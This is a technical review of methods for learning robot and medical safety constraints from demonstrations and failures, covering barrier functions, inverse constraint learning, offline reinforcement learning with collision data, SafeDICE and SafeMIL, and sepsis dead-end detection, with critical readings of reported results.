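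Robey and colleagues avoid gaps by generating the enclosure by computer instead of asking people for it. Their algorithm surrounds the region that expert demonstrations cover with a continuous layer of samples, which count as unsafe. As a result, any state the experts did not come near is off limits, even if it is harmless.

Yang and colleagues say SECURE offers "empirical safety assurances rather than absolute safety guarantees". They explain that task demonstrations may contain unsafe states and that people cannot always demonstrate undesired ones. In driving, for example, even a near-dangerous demonstration could put someone at risk.

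### Labelling only the moment of collision

*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) learns from ordinary failures, but makes a more careful assumption about them than Prabhakar and Billard do. It labels only the collision itself as unsafe and leaves the nine time steps before it unlabelled at first, because some of those states may have been recoverable.

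The algorithm first trains h on the labelled states alone. After the first tenth of training, it starts to label the rest. For each unlabelled state, it checks whether some action leads to a next state that has a positive h and resembles the training data. It labels the state safe if such an action exists and unsafe otherwise. A second network, trained alongside h, proposes the action to try. Just before a collision, no action helps, so that state is labelled unsafe. The state before it may then have only unsafe successors, so the unsafe label can spread backwards from the collision until it reaches a state from which the robot could still have escaped.

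This is close to the definition of the unsafe set, and it suits the first section's example of the braking driver better than whole-attempt labels do. That collision was unavoidable for the last 1.3 seconds. Nine steps of 0.2 seconds, as in Yu and colleagues' simulations, cover 1.8 seconds, which includes the mistake and the half second before it. The number of steps has to suit the machine, though. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop and covers that distance in 2 seconds if nobody brakes, so nine steps would not reach back to the mistake.

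The next state must resemble the training data because a network can give a high h to a state unlike any it has seen, and a learner with a fixed data set cannot test whether that state is safe. Two classifiers with different thresholds judge each state, and if they disagree, the algorithm treats the state as unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues also impose the fall condition on the safest action that the second network can find, rather than on the recorded action. If a person drives at a pedestrian and swerves late, the recording shows that the first action was poor, not that the state was dangerous. They also rescale h during training because they found that its values could otherwise shrink towards zero everywhere, which SECURE's loss does not rule out either.

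For a test among pedestrians, Yu and colleagues drove a wheeled robot by hand for 40 minutes, about 15 in successful attempts and 25 in failures. Over 30 runs per method, the robot succeeded in 93.3 per cent with their method and 46.7 per cent with the standard way of learning a barrier function. Three navigation methods that do not use a learned barrier succeeded in 80.0, 80.0 and 86.7 per cent. The best of these had only two fewer successes than the new method, so the clear finding is the improvement over standard barrier learning. The new method also let the robot pass closer to people, coming within 0.58 metres, against 0.61 to 0.70 for the others. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of an accurate boundary. Passing closer also leaves less room for error, and they attribute all the failures to pedestrians who moved in ways not found in the training data.

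The robot's speed limit was 0.22 m/s, so it could stop almost immediately, and most of the difficulty came from predicting people rather than braking. The method chooses actions by the simpler rule that Yang and colleagues rejected, checking only that the next state is familiar and has a positive h. If no action qualifies, the algorithm returns an error. A slow robot can then stop, but a fast car may have no safe response left. Yu and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete guarantee of safety.

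### Barriers without safety labels

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use no safety labels at all. They start from adversarial imitation, the family of methods to which AIRL belongs, and require its classifier to have the form of a barrier function. For a step from state s to state s′ its score is

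q = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s))

which is positive when the step satisfies the fall condition. During training, expert states count as safe and the learner's own states count as unsafe. A learner that keeps driving into walls produces many states next to walls that the expert never visits, so h becomes negative there. The learner in turn gets more reward for steps with a higher q.

The method's weakness is its assumption that everything the learner does is unsafe. As the learner improves, it visits the same harmless states as the expert, so these states are labelled both safe and unsafe. Prabhakar and Billard faced the same conflict at points shared by successes and failures, but their slack variables resolve it in favour of the successes, whereas adversarial imitation keeps pushing h towards both labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their functions can be too conservative when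 the experts show only a few of the valid ways to do a task.

In a simulated maze with a wall that was not there during training, two existing imitation methods, GAIL and MPAIL, collided in 20.5 and 12.3 per cent of runs. With the barrier form, neither collided, but MPAIL's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.338. A third method, AIRL, had no collisions with or without the barrier form. All the methods learned by trial and error in simulation, and collisions continued during training, though they became less frequent.

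The researchers then put the trained systems on a small robot car and ran each version 20 times, five times in each of four obstacle layouts.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GAIL with a barrier function | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with a barrier function | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row, for MPAIL, is the most informative. MPAIL plans ahead using the learned function, and the barrier form made it both safer and more successful. GAIL's zero collisions are weaker evidence of safety because it reached the goal only once, and a robot that makes little progress has few chances to hit anything. For either method, 20 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent.

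Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that demonstrations known to be unsafe could go directly into the unsafe data, but they leave this for future work. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) instead infers a constraint from expert demonstrations, then trains the barrier function on it.

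## Inferring the unsafe set from successful demonstrations alone

A successful demonstration can reveal a danger indirectly if we know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. If an expert takes a long route when a shorter one exists, something on the shorter route was probably forbidden. Inverse constraint learning infers forbidden states from such choices. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it usually assumes the expert's reward or cost function is known.

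### A shortcut nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Suppose an expert drives a robot across a floor divided into square cells, using as few permitted cells as possible. The expert's route uses 14 cells, but the robot is physically able to drive a 10-cell route between the same start and goal. The expert would have taken the shorter route if all 10 cells were permitted, so at least one of them is forbidden. Other demonstrations passed safely through nine of them, so the tenth must be forbidden, although nobody has entered it.

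The algorithm gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The variables must satisfy

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of every demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of every cheaper route

In the example, nine of the ten variables are 0, so the last must be 1. If the demonstrations had covered only eight of the cells, one or both of the other two could be forbidden. To test whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the algorithm sets the cell's variable to 0 and searches for a solution. If there is none, the cell is forbidden in every explanation of the data.

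The algorithm randomly alters a demonstration and keeps the routes that obey the dynamics, reach the goal and have a lower cost. A route that differs from the demonstration in many places is not very informative, because any of the new cells could be the forbidden one. The algorithm therefore also alters short stretches. If a lower-cost route changes only one state, that state must be forbidden.

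Chou and colleagues tried this on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. There are about 33.6 million ways to label the 25 cells as safe or unsafe. The table shows how many remained possible after each demonstration.

| Evidence used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrated cells and cheaper routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

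The last three possibilities differ only in which of two cells are forbidden. Every shortcut that could show whether either cell is forbidden passes through both, so one can prove that at least one of the cells is forbidden but not which.

### When the conclusion is guaranteed

The proof that the tenth cell is unsafe holds only if the cost function and the dynamics are known. If the expert avoided the shortcut because its floor was rough, or because the robot could not make one of the turns, the cell may be harmless.

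The expert must also be close to optimal. If a demonstration may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best permitted route, only routes that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ count as forbidden. With δ = 0.1, the threshold in the example is 14/1.1, or 12.7, so the 10-cell route still counts as forbidden. With δ = 0.5, the threshold is 9.3, so that route can no longer be inferred to be forbidden. In an experiment with people steering a car in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated routes below 90 per cent of the demonstrated cost as certainly forbidden. They gave routes between 90 and 100 per cent a probability of being forbidden that fell from 1 to 0 as the cost rose. The error was larger than in any of their other experiments.

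Finally, each cell must be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If a post stands in one half of a cell and the expert drove through the other half, the algorithm counts the whole cell as safe. If the shortcut fails because it hits the post, the algorithm then marks the wrong cell as unsafe.

Under these assumptions, and if the recordings include a point in every cell that a route crosses, the cells that the algorithm proves forbidden all lie inside the true forbidden region, so they form an inner estimate of it. Without those points, the estimate may extend beyond the region by as far as the robot could travel during the longest altered stretch. In a simulated car test, that stretch lasted 14.1 seconds, and the algorithm marked a cluster of permitted cells as forbidden.

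An inner estimate can also be very small. For the algorithm to prove that a state is forbidden, every other state on the route must be known to be safe, including the ones just before and after. The forbidden state must therefore lie within one step of the region's edge. Knowing this outer layer would be enough to keep a robot out, since it would have to land in the layer before reaching the interior, but the algorithm can usually identify only part of it. When the cost is path length, for example, no shortcut passes through just one forbidden state along a long straight edge, so the algorithm cannot prove that any state there is forbidden.

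*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) fills such gaps by assuming that the forbidden region has a known type of shape. If the region is a box, for example, a few points on its sides limit where the rest can be. The algorithm considers every box that fits the data. It classifies a state as certainly forbidden if all of them contain it, certainly permitted if none does, and unknown otherwise. This gives inner estimates of both the permitted and the forbidden states. The method recovered the exact limits on a simulated quadrotor's turning rates from two demonstrations, though the researchers chose demonstrations that were informative about the constraint.

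The guarantee holds only if the chosen family of shapes can represent the unsafe region. A U-shaped region, for example, needs three boxes. After two demonstrations, two boxes still fitted the data, and the algorithm wrongly marked some permitted states as forbidden. The error disappeared when another demonstration required three boxes. Allowing more boxes than necessary preserves the guarantee but leaves more states unknown. The data alone can't provide a safe upper limit on the number of boxes, because it contains no evidence of obstacles that never affected a demonstration.

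A third method, from *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), requires less of the expert. A demonstration only has to be better than its close neighbours, so the expert may overlook a completely different and better route. The cost may also contain unknown parameters. Any small change that would lower the cost of such a demonstration must violate a constraint. For example, if a small shift at some point would shorten a path, the path must be touching a constraint there. The inner estimates remain guaranteed under further assumptions, including a suitable family of shapes.

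### Two sets that fit the same demonstrations

Chou and colleagues use "unsafe set" to mean the failure set, which contains the states that the constraint forbids, such as contact with an obstacle. Qadri and colleagues proved that, in the ideal case, inverse constraint learning recovers a larger set that also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable.

Their lemma compares an expert told only to avoid the failure set with an expert told to avoid the whole unsafe set. If both maximise the same reward, the same policies are optimal for both. This is because an expert who never fails can't have entered the unsafe set, since failure would have followed. An expert who never enters the unsafe set also avoids the failure set, which is part of it. The two instructions therefore permit the same behaviour, and safe demonstrations cannot show which one the expert was following.

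The first step assumes that entering the unsafe set always leads to failure, but the definition of that set is based on the worst possible disturbance. On a calm day, a demonstrator might pass safely through a state from which a gust would have caused a crash. A learner would have evidence that this state is safe, so the lemma applies fully only if the worst disturbances also occur during the demonstrations.

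The theorem shows which set a learner ends up with. The learner first trains a policy for the expert's reward with no constraint, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states that this policy visits from those the expert visits. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s))

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. If the learner spends 2 per cent of its time somewhere and the expert 4 per cent, the score is −0.69. If the expert spends 0.02 per cent of its time there, the score is 4.6, and if the expert never goes there, it is infinite. The learned failure region consists of the states with an infinite score.

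To complete the proof, Qadri and colleagues assume that the expert acts partly at random, preferring better actions but giving every permitted action some probability. Such an expert visits every safe state at least occasionally and never enters the unsafe set. The unconstrained learner is random in the same way but visits every state, including the unsafe ones. The score is therefore infinite throughout the unsafe set and finite elsewhere.

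This result is consistent with the grid guarantee. The failure set and the unsafe set both satisfy the two grid conditions, because the demonstrations avoid both sets and every forbidden route enters both. A cell that *all* explanations forbid must therefore be in the failure set. Qadri and colleagues' learner instead marks every state the expert never visits, which gives the largest set that fits the demonstrations.

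The difference also affects what "guaranteed safe" means. If the assumed shape is a box of positions that doesn't depend on speed, the guarantee means only that the car has not hit anything yet. The 2019 method may then certify a position a few metres from a wall as safe even for a car going too fast to stop.

### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. The car had to pass a round obstacle of radius 1. It moved forwards at 0.6 units per second, and its two controls could change that speed and turn it. Both controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in the agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in the sluggish version. A disturbance could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

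The two versions have different unsafe sets because they can reverse at different speeds. An agile car facing the obstacle can reverse at 0.9 units per second, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. A sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can carry it into the obstacle if the car does not turn away early enough.

Qadri and colleagues trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations for each version of the car, with different starts and goals. They ran an existing algorithm for inverse constraint learning from several tasks, then compared its output with unsafe sets computed numerically on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. The learned regions looked similar to the computed sets. For the agile car the region was close to the obstacle itself, and for the sluggish car it was larger. They suggest that earlier researchers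 thought they were recovering the failure set because they tested on agile systems, where the failure set and the unsafe set are almost the same.

The evidence is mainly visual. The researchers also plotted accuracy scores over three training runs and took them as evidence of a match with the unsafe set, but according to the caption, accuracy was measured against the failure set. They attribute the errors to states that the experts did not cover. In practice, the network's score is limited to between −1 and 1, and they counted states above 0.6 as unsafe. A safe state that the expert rarely visits can easily exceed that threshold.

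### Staying where the expert goes

If the expert visits every safe state, the unsafe set is every state the expert never visits, and we can find it without knowing the reward. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) took this more direct approach in *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, estimating the region the expert visits and trying to keep the robot inside it.

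Their estimate is a function g that is positive inside the region and negative outside. The robot follows its learned policy as long as g(x) > λ‖u‖, where u is the next action and λ is a constant, so larger movements require a larger g(x). When the condition fails, the robot makes a tiny random movement and checks whether g rose or fell. It then takes a small step in whichever direction raises g. The permitted steps shrink towards zero near the edge, so at worst the robot stops. This works without a model of the dynamics.

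Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never violates the constraints if an action u moves the state by at most K‖u‖, g changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the estimated region contains no forbidden states. Setting λ = LK then ensures that no permitted action can make g negative. The proof compares g at consecutive time steps, but the method can use a separate estimate for each step, so a state inside one estimated region may be outside the next. Stopping in that case would still be safe, because the robot would be at rest in a permitted state.

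The first condition holds for robots that come to rest after every action. A car with momentum violates it, since the car keeps moving when the action is zero. The condition about forbidden states is harder to check. An estimate fitted to scattered points also has to cover the space between them, and successful demonstrations do not show whether there is an obstacle there.

In a simulated pushing task, the method reduced collisions by 83 per cent but completed 65 per cent as many attempts as the same policy without it. The researchers also had a da Vinci surgical robot follow a line on gauze while a moving platform disturbed it. With the method, successful runs rose from 24 to 52 per cent and collisions fell from 76 to 12 per cent, while the other 36 per cent of runs ended in neither. A collision meant straying more than 4 millimetres from the line, which never happened in the demonstrations.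 The forbidden region was therefore almost by definition where the demonstrator had not been, which favours this method. In a task with large harmless areas that no demonstration visited, the robot would stop unnecessarily more often.

### Using a learned region on another vehicle

Suppose a lorry can brake at 2.5 m/s² and a van at 5 m/s². From 10 m/s the lorry needs 20 metres to stop and the van needs 10.

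A region learned from the lorry restricts the van more than necessary. At 15 metres from a wall, it limits the van to 8.7 m/s, though the van's own brakes would allow 12.2 m/s. The restriction can also make a task impossible. If the regions learned from a sluggish vehicle around two posts overlap, an agile vehicle that uses them is not allowed through the gap between the posts, even though it could drive through.

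Conversely, a lorry that uses the van's region may brake too late. At 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the lorry is outside that region but can no longer stop in time. If a filter applies the brakes only when the lorry reaches the region, at 10 metres, the lorry hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The lorry needs a planner that predicts its motion from its own braking ability. Such a planner would reject any plan that starts braking less than 20 metres from the wall, because the lorry would enter the forbidden region. By Qadri and colleagues' lemma, a sluggish vehicle that plans this way around the failure set behaves exactly as if it had been given its own unsafe set.

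If a *moderately* agile vehicle can do everything a sluggish one can, forbidding its unsafe set does not make the sluggish one too cautious, contrary to what Qadri and colleagues write. Suppose the lorry has a plan that avoids the wall forever. If the plan entered the van's unsafe set, the van could not avoid the wall from there, and neither could the lorry, which contradicts the assumption. Every safe plan for the lorry therefore avoids the van's unsafe set, so forbidding that set rules out none of them. The lorry can become too cautious if each vehicle can do something the other can't, for example if one brakes harder and the other turns more sharply.

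Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by learning a region for each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the regions share. For the lorry and the van, this gives the van's region, because it lies inside the lorry's. If the vehicles differ only in agility, the result is no better than the region of the most agile one, but vehicles with different strengths would rule out more states.

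They also suggest learning constraints on features that do not depend on the dynamics. An experiment by Chou and colleagues shows what this could look like. A robot on hilly ground would slip where the slope was 0.05 or more. The algorithm recovered this limit exactly from a single demonstration, on a scale with steps of 0.005. The same robot could use the limit on other hills, but a robot with better grip would have a different limit.

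### Training a barrier function on the inferred region

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the inferred region to provide the safety labels needed to train a barrier function. The method starts with a model of the dynamics and a controller that steers toward the goal without accounting for safety. It assumes that the expert behaves like this controller except where safety requires otherwise.

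A network learns to output 1 for states from simulated runs and −1 for states from the demonstrations. The method then simulates the careless controller, labels each state as safe or unsafe by comparing the network's score with a threshold, and trains a barrier function on the labels. It filters the controller with the barrier function, simulates again, and uses the new runs to correct the network. Most experiments used a faster search over a grid of actions instead of the barrier function until the last round.

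The researchers compared the result with a barrier function trained on true safety labels for the simulated states.

| Simulated task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
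| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The paper describes the performance as comparable. That is fair for the first three tasks but not for the quadrotor, which collided more than ten times as often with inferred labels as with true ones. Training the barrier function in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3 per cent, still about six times the rate with true labels. Two earlier methods that learn barriers from expert demonstrations had collision rates of 65.7 and 75.0 per cent on this task.

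The experts in these tests were controllers filtered by barrier functions, which behave exactly as the method assumes. People would probably also depart from the careless controller for reasons other than safety, and the method would then treat the states they avoided as unsafe. Even with the ideal experts, the method marked areas far from the obstacle as unsafe in the first task, because the demonstrations stayed near the middle.

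The results also depend heavily on the threshold for labelling a state unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across tasks. The researchers suggest trying several values on validation data. If that means counting collisions, someone must already be able to recognise a collision, but the method is meant for dangers that are hard to specify.

### What labelled failures would add

The quadrotor results suggest that labels can help a lot when successful demonstrations leave the boundary unclear. But the true labels in that comparison marked individual states rather than whole attempts.

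A failed attempt fits directly into the grid method. If the failure means that the robot entered a forbidden state, at least one cell on its path must be forbidden, which is the same condition that the algorithm imposes on a lower-cost route. The failure label establishes this without any reasoning about what an optimal expert would have done, so neither the cost nor the demonstrator's skill matters for that attempt.

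Failed demonstrations can also reveal hazards that can't be inferred from the shortcuts experts avoid. Suppose the shortest route runs along a straight wall, and experts take it. Their choices don't prove that the wall is there, because they would take the same route without it. If a novice scrapes the wall on a path through eight cells, and successful demonstrations have covered seven of them, the eighth must be unsafe. Similarly, a collision inside the region that Lee and colleagues' method classifies as safe would show that the estimate is wrong.

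This evidence is only as reliable as the labels. If somebody marks an attempt as a failure because it was too slow, the algorithm will still look for a forbidden cell on its path. If successes have covered all but one of the cells on that path, the algorithm will conclude that the remaining one must be forbidden, even if it is safe.

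## Collision data in robot navigation

The grid method can use a collision directly because a small grid has few cells to consider, but an indoor robot faces far more states. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the laser scanner alone returns about 1,080 distances at each moment, so two recordings practically never contain the same state. The researchers therefore train neural networks on both collisions and successes to estimate how well things will go from any state, rather than reasoning about states individually.

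The robot has to reach a given position without planning a route on a map. The data set contains 200,000 time steps, about 11 hours of driving, from one simulated room 10 metres square. An existing navigation program drove the robot. Nine tenths of the steps come from attempts that reached the goal and one tenth from attempts that ended in a collision.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed data set like this one. The data include the reward that followed each recorded action, but the learner can't try actions itself. This makes the method attractive where experiments would be dangerous, including in medicine. It also means that if the learner overestimates the value of an unrecorded action, nothing corrects the error.

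Each time step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the goal, a fixed penalty for a collision, or otherwise an amount proportional to progress towards the goal. The method therefore requires data on which attempts failed and when each collision happened, both of which a simulator records automatically.

### Values from all the data, actions from successes

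Wang and colleagues train their value functions on both successful runs and collisions, but train their policy only on successes, because the actions that led to a collision are bad examples to copy. They do this within an existing algorithm, implicit Q-learning, which trains three networks, each with its own loss.

The first network estimates Q(s, a), how well things will go after taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards

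r + 0.99 V(s′)

where r is the recorded reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The action just before a collision gets a low Q because of the penalty. If the state where the robot took that action then gets a low V, the actions leading to that state lose value too, and the warning spreads backwards.

The second network estimates V(s) from the Q values of the actions recorded in s. It minimises a squared error, weighted by 0.7 when Q is above V and by 0.3 when Q is below. If half the recorded actions in a state have a Q of 10 and the other half have a Q of 0, V settles at 7 instead of the average, 5. The weighting favours the better actions because a good policy would choose them.

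The third network is the policy. It minimises the sum of

−log π(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

over the successful time steps, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. This is behavioural cloning with weights. An action whose Q is 1 above V counts 2.7 times as much as an action whose Q equals V, and no weight may exceed 100.

A sampling ratio controls how much collision data the two value networks receive. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.015, so only about 4 of the 256 time steps in each training batch come from collisions, although collisions make up 10 per cent of the data set. They chose a low ratio so that the robot would not become too cautious, but report no results for other ratios.

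### Mixing in the collisions did not help

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of using the recordings. They tested each in the training room and in two rooms the robot had not seen, with 50 navigation tasks per room and, according to the paper, three independent trials. The figures are percentages of attempts.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Collided, training room | Collided, hardest room |
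|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning of successes | 82.2 ± 4.0 | 13.1 ± 3.7 | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 30.7 ± 6.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning, successes only | 83.3 ± 2.9 | 12.3 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 3.4 | 27.4 ± 2.7 |
| Implicit Q-learning, collisions mixed in | 80.8 ± 3.9 | 14.8 ± 3.0 | 7.2 ± 2.7 | 32.4 ± 4.3 |
| Asymmetric method | 85.3 ± 2.5 | 10.9 ± 1.6 | 4.7 ± 0.9 | 25.3 ± 1.9 |

Simply adding the collisions to the training data gave the worst results. In all three rooms, the learner trained with them collided more often than the same learner trained without them. The overall difference is 2.5 percentage points, less than the ± figure for either method, so the experiment gives no sign that adding collisions this way helps, and only weak evidence that it hurts.

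The asymmetric method had the lowest collision rate in every room. Its 3.9-point lead over naive mixing is larger than either method's ± figure. Its lead over the successes-only learner is only 1.4 points, which is within the spread and amounts to 49 collisions versus about 55 in 450 attempts. The comparison with the successes-only learner matters more, because anyone who has collision data can choose not to use it.

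The ± figures appear to be standard deviations between runs, and each overall ± figure is the average of the figures for the three rooms. The spread of the overall rate would be smaller than this average if results in the three rooms varied independently. The successes-only learner's figure would then be about 1.6, still more than the 1.4-point gap. The number of runs also seems to differ between methods. In each room, the asymmetric method's percentages are multiples of two thirds, as three runs of 50 tasks would produce, while those for naive mixing are multiples of 0.4, which fits five runs.

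Wang and colleagues also tried the policies on real robots, without further training. On a small wheeled robot in three indoor settings, the asymmetric method completed its tasks without a collision, while the others hit something or got stuck. On a four-legged robot, it was the only method to reach the goal, and it also avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. Wang and colleagues show the robots' paths but don't report how many trials they ran with each method. The trials show that the policy can work outside the simulator and on a different machine, but not whether it collides less often than the successes-only policy.

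### How a collision can change the policy

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to collisions lowering the value of unsafe actions, which the policy then avoids. But the asymmetric policy never trains on the actions from failed attempts, so it would not copy them whatever their value, and neither does the successes-only policy. Collisions can affect the asymmetric policy only by changing the weights on successful actions.

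Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a narrow doorway or a wide one, and the successful attempts used both equally often. Based on the successes alone, both doorways have a value of 10, so the policy gives the same weight to steering towards either. Now suppose half of the recorded attempts at the narrow doorway ended in a collision, with a Q of 0. If the value networks were trained on the data in its original proportions, the narrow doorway's value would fall to 7. With a sampling ratio of 0.015, they are trained on far fewer of the collisions, and the value falls only to about 9.4.

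That difference also affects the choice between the doorways. Steering towards the wide doorway gets 63 per cent of the weight with the low ratio, instead of half, and would get 95 per cent with the original proportions. These numbers depend on the size of the rewards, which the paper does not give, but the sampling ratio could have a large effect on how strongly collisions influence the policy.

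It also complicates the comparison with naive mixing, because the two methods differ both in whether the policy trains on collisions and in the share of collision data that the value networks receive. Testing the asymmetric method with a 10 per cent share would have separated the two effects.

There is still a good reason to keep collisions out of the policy's training. If only failed attempts passed through a state, V there is fitted entirely to their actions. If the robot acted similarly each time, Q and V are almost equal, however low both are, so the weight is close to 1. Naive mixing then trains the policy to repeat the last moves before a crash about as strongly as behavioural cloning would.

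### States that no success visited

Removing those actions leaves the policy with no training data in such states. The policy network still outputs an action there, extrapolated from states that successful attempts visited. The value networks may correctly rate the state as dangerous, but the finished robot drives using only the policy.

Wang and colleagues present their method as a remedy for robots that stray into states their demonstrations did not cover. The method can make straying less likely by favouring successful actions that lead away from places where crashes occurred, but it does not teach the robot what to do once it has strayed. At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the simulated robot could probably have stopped in time in many of these states, but the policy's loss does not train it to stop.

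One could use the Q network to compare several actions at each moment, somewhat as Yu and colleagues' robot uses its learned barrier function. But Q is reliable only for actions like those in the data. If every recorded robot in a certain state kept going and crashed, the data contain no example of a robot that stopped there and avoided the crash.

### A few known failures among many unlabelled recordings

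Wang and colleagues' method requires knowing which attempts succeeded. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of labelled failures and a large unlabelled set containing both safe and unsafe behaviour. The labelled failures are "non-preferred" demonstrations, which do the task well but break a safety limit, as when a driver arrives early by running red lights.

SafeDICE treats the unlabelled set as a mixture. If a share α of it is unsafe behaviour, then

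d_safe = (d_unlabelled − α d_unsafe) / (1 − α)

where each d describes how often a state and action occur. Since α is unknown, the algorithm uses the largest value that leaves no frequency negative. The delivery robot from the section on subtracting demonstrations shows why this works better than subtracting failures from successes. Suppose 40 per cent of the unlabelled data comes from robots that slid into the spill. The passage then accounts for 38 per cent of the unlabelled time and the spill for 12 per cent. The failures spent 50 and 30 per cent of their time in those regions. The largest possible α is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4, and the subtraction gives 30 per cent for the passage and zero for the spill, exactly as in the successful attempts. The harmless passage keeps its proper share, because the algorithm removes only the failures' contribution to the mixture.

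The algorithm then clones the unlabelled actions, giving more weight to those that the safe behaviour would include. Jang and colleagues used 10 labelled failures and 2,000 unlabelled demonstrations in a simulated walking task with a limit on joint speed. The share of runs that broke the limit fell from 22 per cent with plain cloning to 0 per cent, rounded to the nearest whole number. In a navigation task with hazards to avoid, the corresponding share fell only from 38 to 21 per cent.

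*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost for each state and action. It compares groups of short extracts, one group from labelled failures and one from an unlabelled mixture of demonstrations. A single extract from a failure may be harmless, but a large group of them should be more dangerous on average than a group from the mixture. The method therefore trains a network to give the group from failures a higher total cost. It then trains a policy to imitate the unlabelled demonstrations, giving less weight to those with higher costs.

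With 50 failures and 200 unlabelled demonstrations, SafeMIL was safer than the best alternative on four of six simulated tasks. On a swimming task with a speed limit, its safety cost was 10.2 above that of a reference method that knew the true costs and rewards, while the best alternative's was 60.4 above. But when a robot had to circle close to a boundary without crossing it, SafeMIL's excess cost was 39.2, against 4.8 for a method that learns from comparisons between demonstrations. SafeDICE did worse than plain cloning on the swimming task, at 142.6 against 89.8. However, Burnwal and colleagues ran SafeDICE themselves with much less unlabelled data than its developers had used, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

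SafeDICE and SafeMIL both reweight recorded actions, so they share the asymmetric method's weakness in states that the recordings don't cover. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) goes further by limiting the expected future cost of the actions that the policy itself would choose. This can discourage actions that appear in no demonstration, but their estimated cost is then an extrapolation.

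*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses some demonstrations that are known to be safe but slow, and others that are efficient but possibly unsafe. The policy imitates the efficient demonstrations as closely as possible while using only states and actions that also appear in the safe ones. This avoids relying on cost estimates for unfamiliar actions. However, if a push or a sensor error takes the robot outside the states in the safe demonstrations, no action satisfies this constraint.

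## Dead-end states in intensive-care records

Researchers cannot ethically let patients die to find out which treatments to avoid. But hospital records show what doctors did and whether each patient survived, so they already include failures. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

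The researchers were looking for dead ends, which are states from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. In MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian compares this to driving down a road that leads nowhere, where every foot of the road is part of the dead end, not just the last one. Dead ends are a narrower category than the unsafe set, which assumes the worst luck, because no luck can save a patient in a dead end.

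The opposite of a dead end is a rescue state, from which recovery is certain if doctors choose the right treatment at every later step. A patient can leave a rescue state if given the wrong treatment, but can never leave a dead end.

### Two values for each treatment

Wang and colleagues combined collisions, progress and arrival into a single score for their robot. Fatemi and colleagues' method, Dead-end Discovery (DeD), learns separate value functions for death and recovery. The reward for Q_D, the death function, is −1 when the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The reward for Q_R, the recovery function, is +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Rewards are not discounted over time, so a death two days away counts as much as one four hours away.

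With these rewards, −Q_D(s, a) is the probability that a patient in state s dies after treatment a, even if doctors make the best choice at every later step. It has three parts:

−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies immediately. M_D is the probability that neither happens but the patient dies later despite the best treatment.

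Suppose a treatment leads to a dead end half the time and to immediate death 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases, one patient in four dies even with the best care, which adds another 10 per cent. The total risk is 70 per cent, so Q_D is −0.7.

The treatment-avoidance rule, which Fatemi and colleagues call treatment security, is that if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability λ or more, doctors should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. In the example, that means at most 40 per cent of the time. Since nobody knows P_D and F_D directly, DeD uses a stricter limit that it can estimate:

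π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

This allows the treatment at most 30 per cent of the time.

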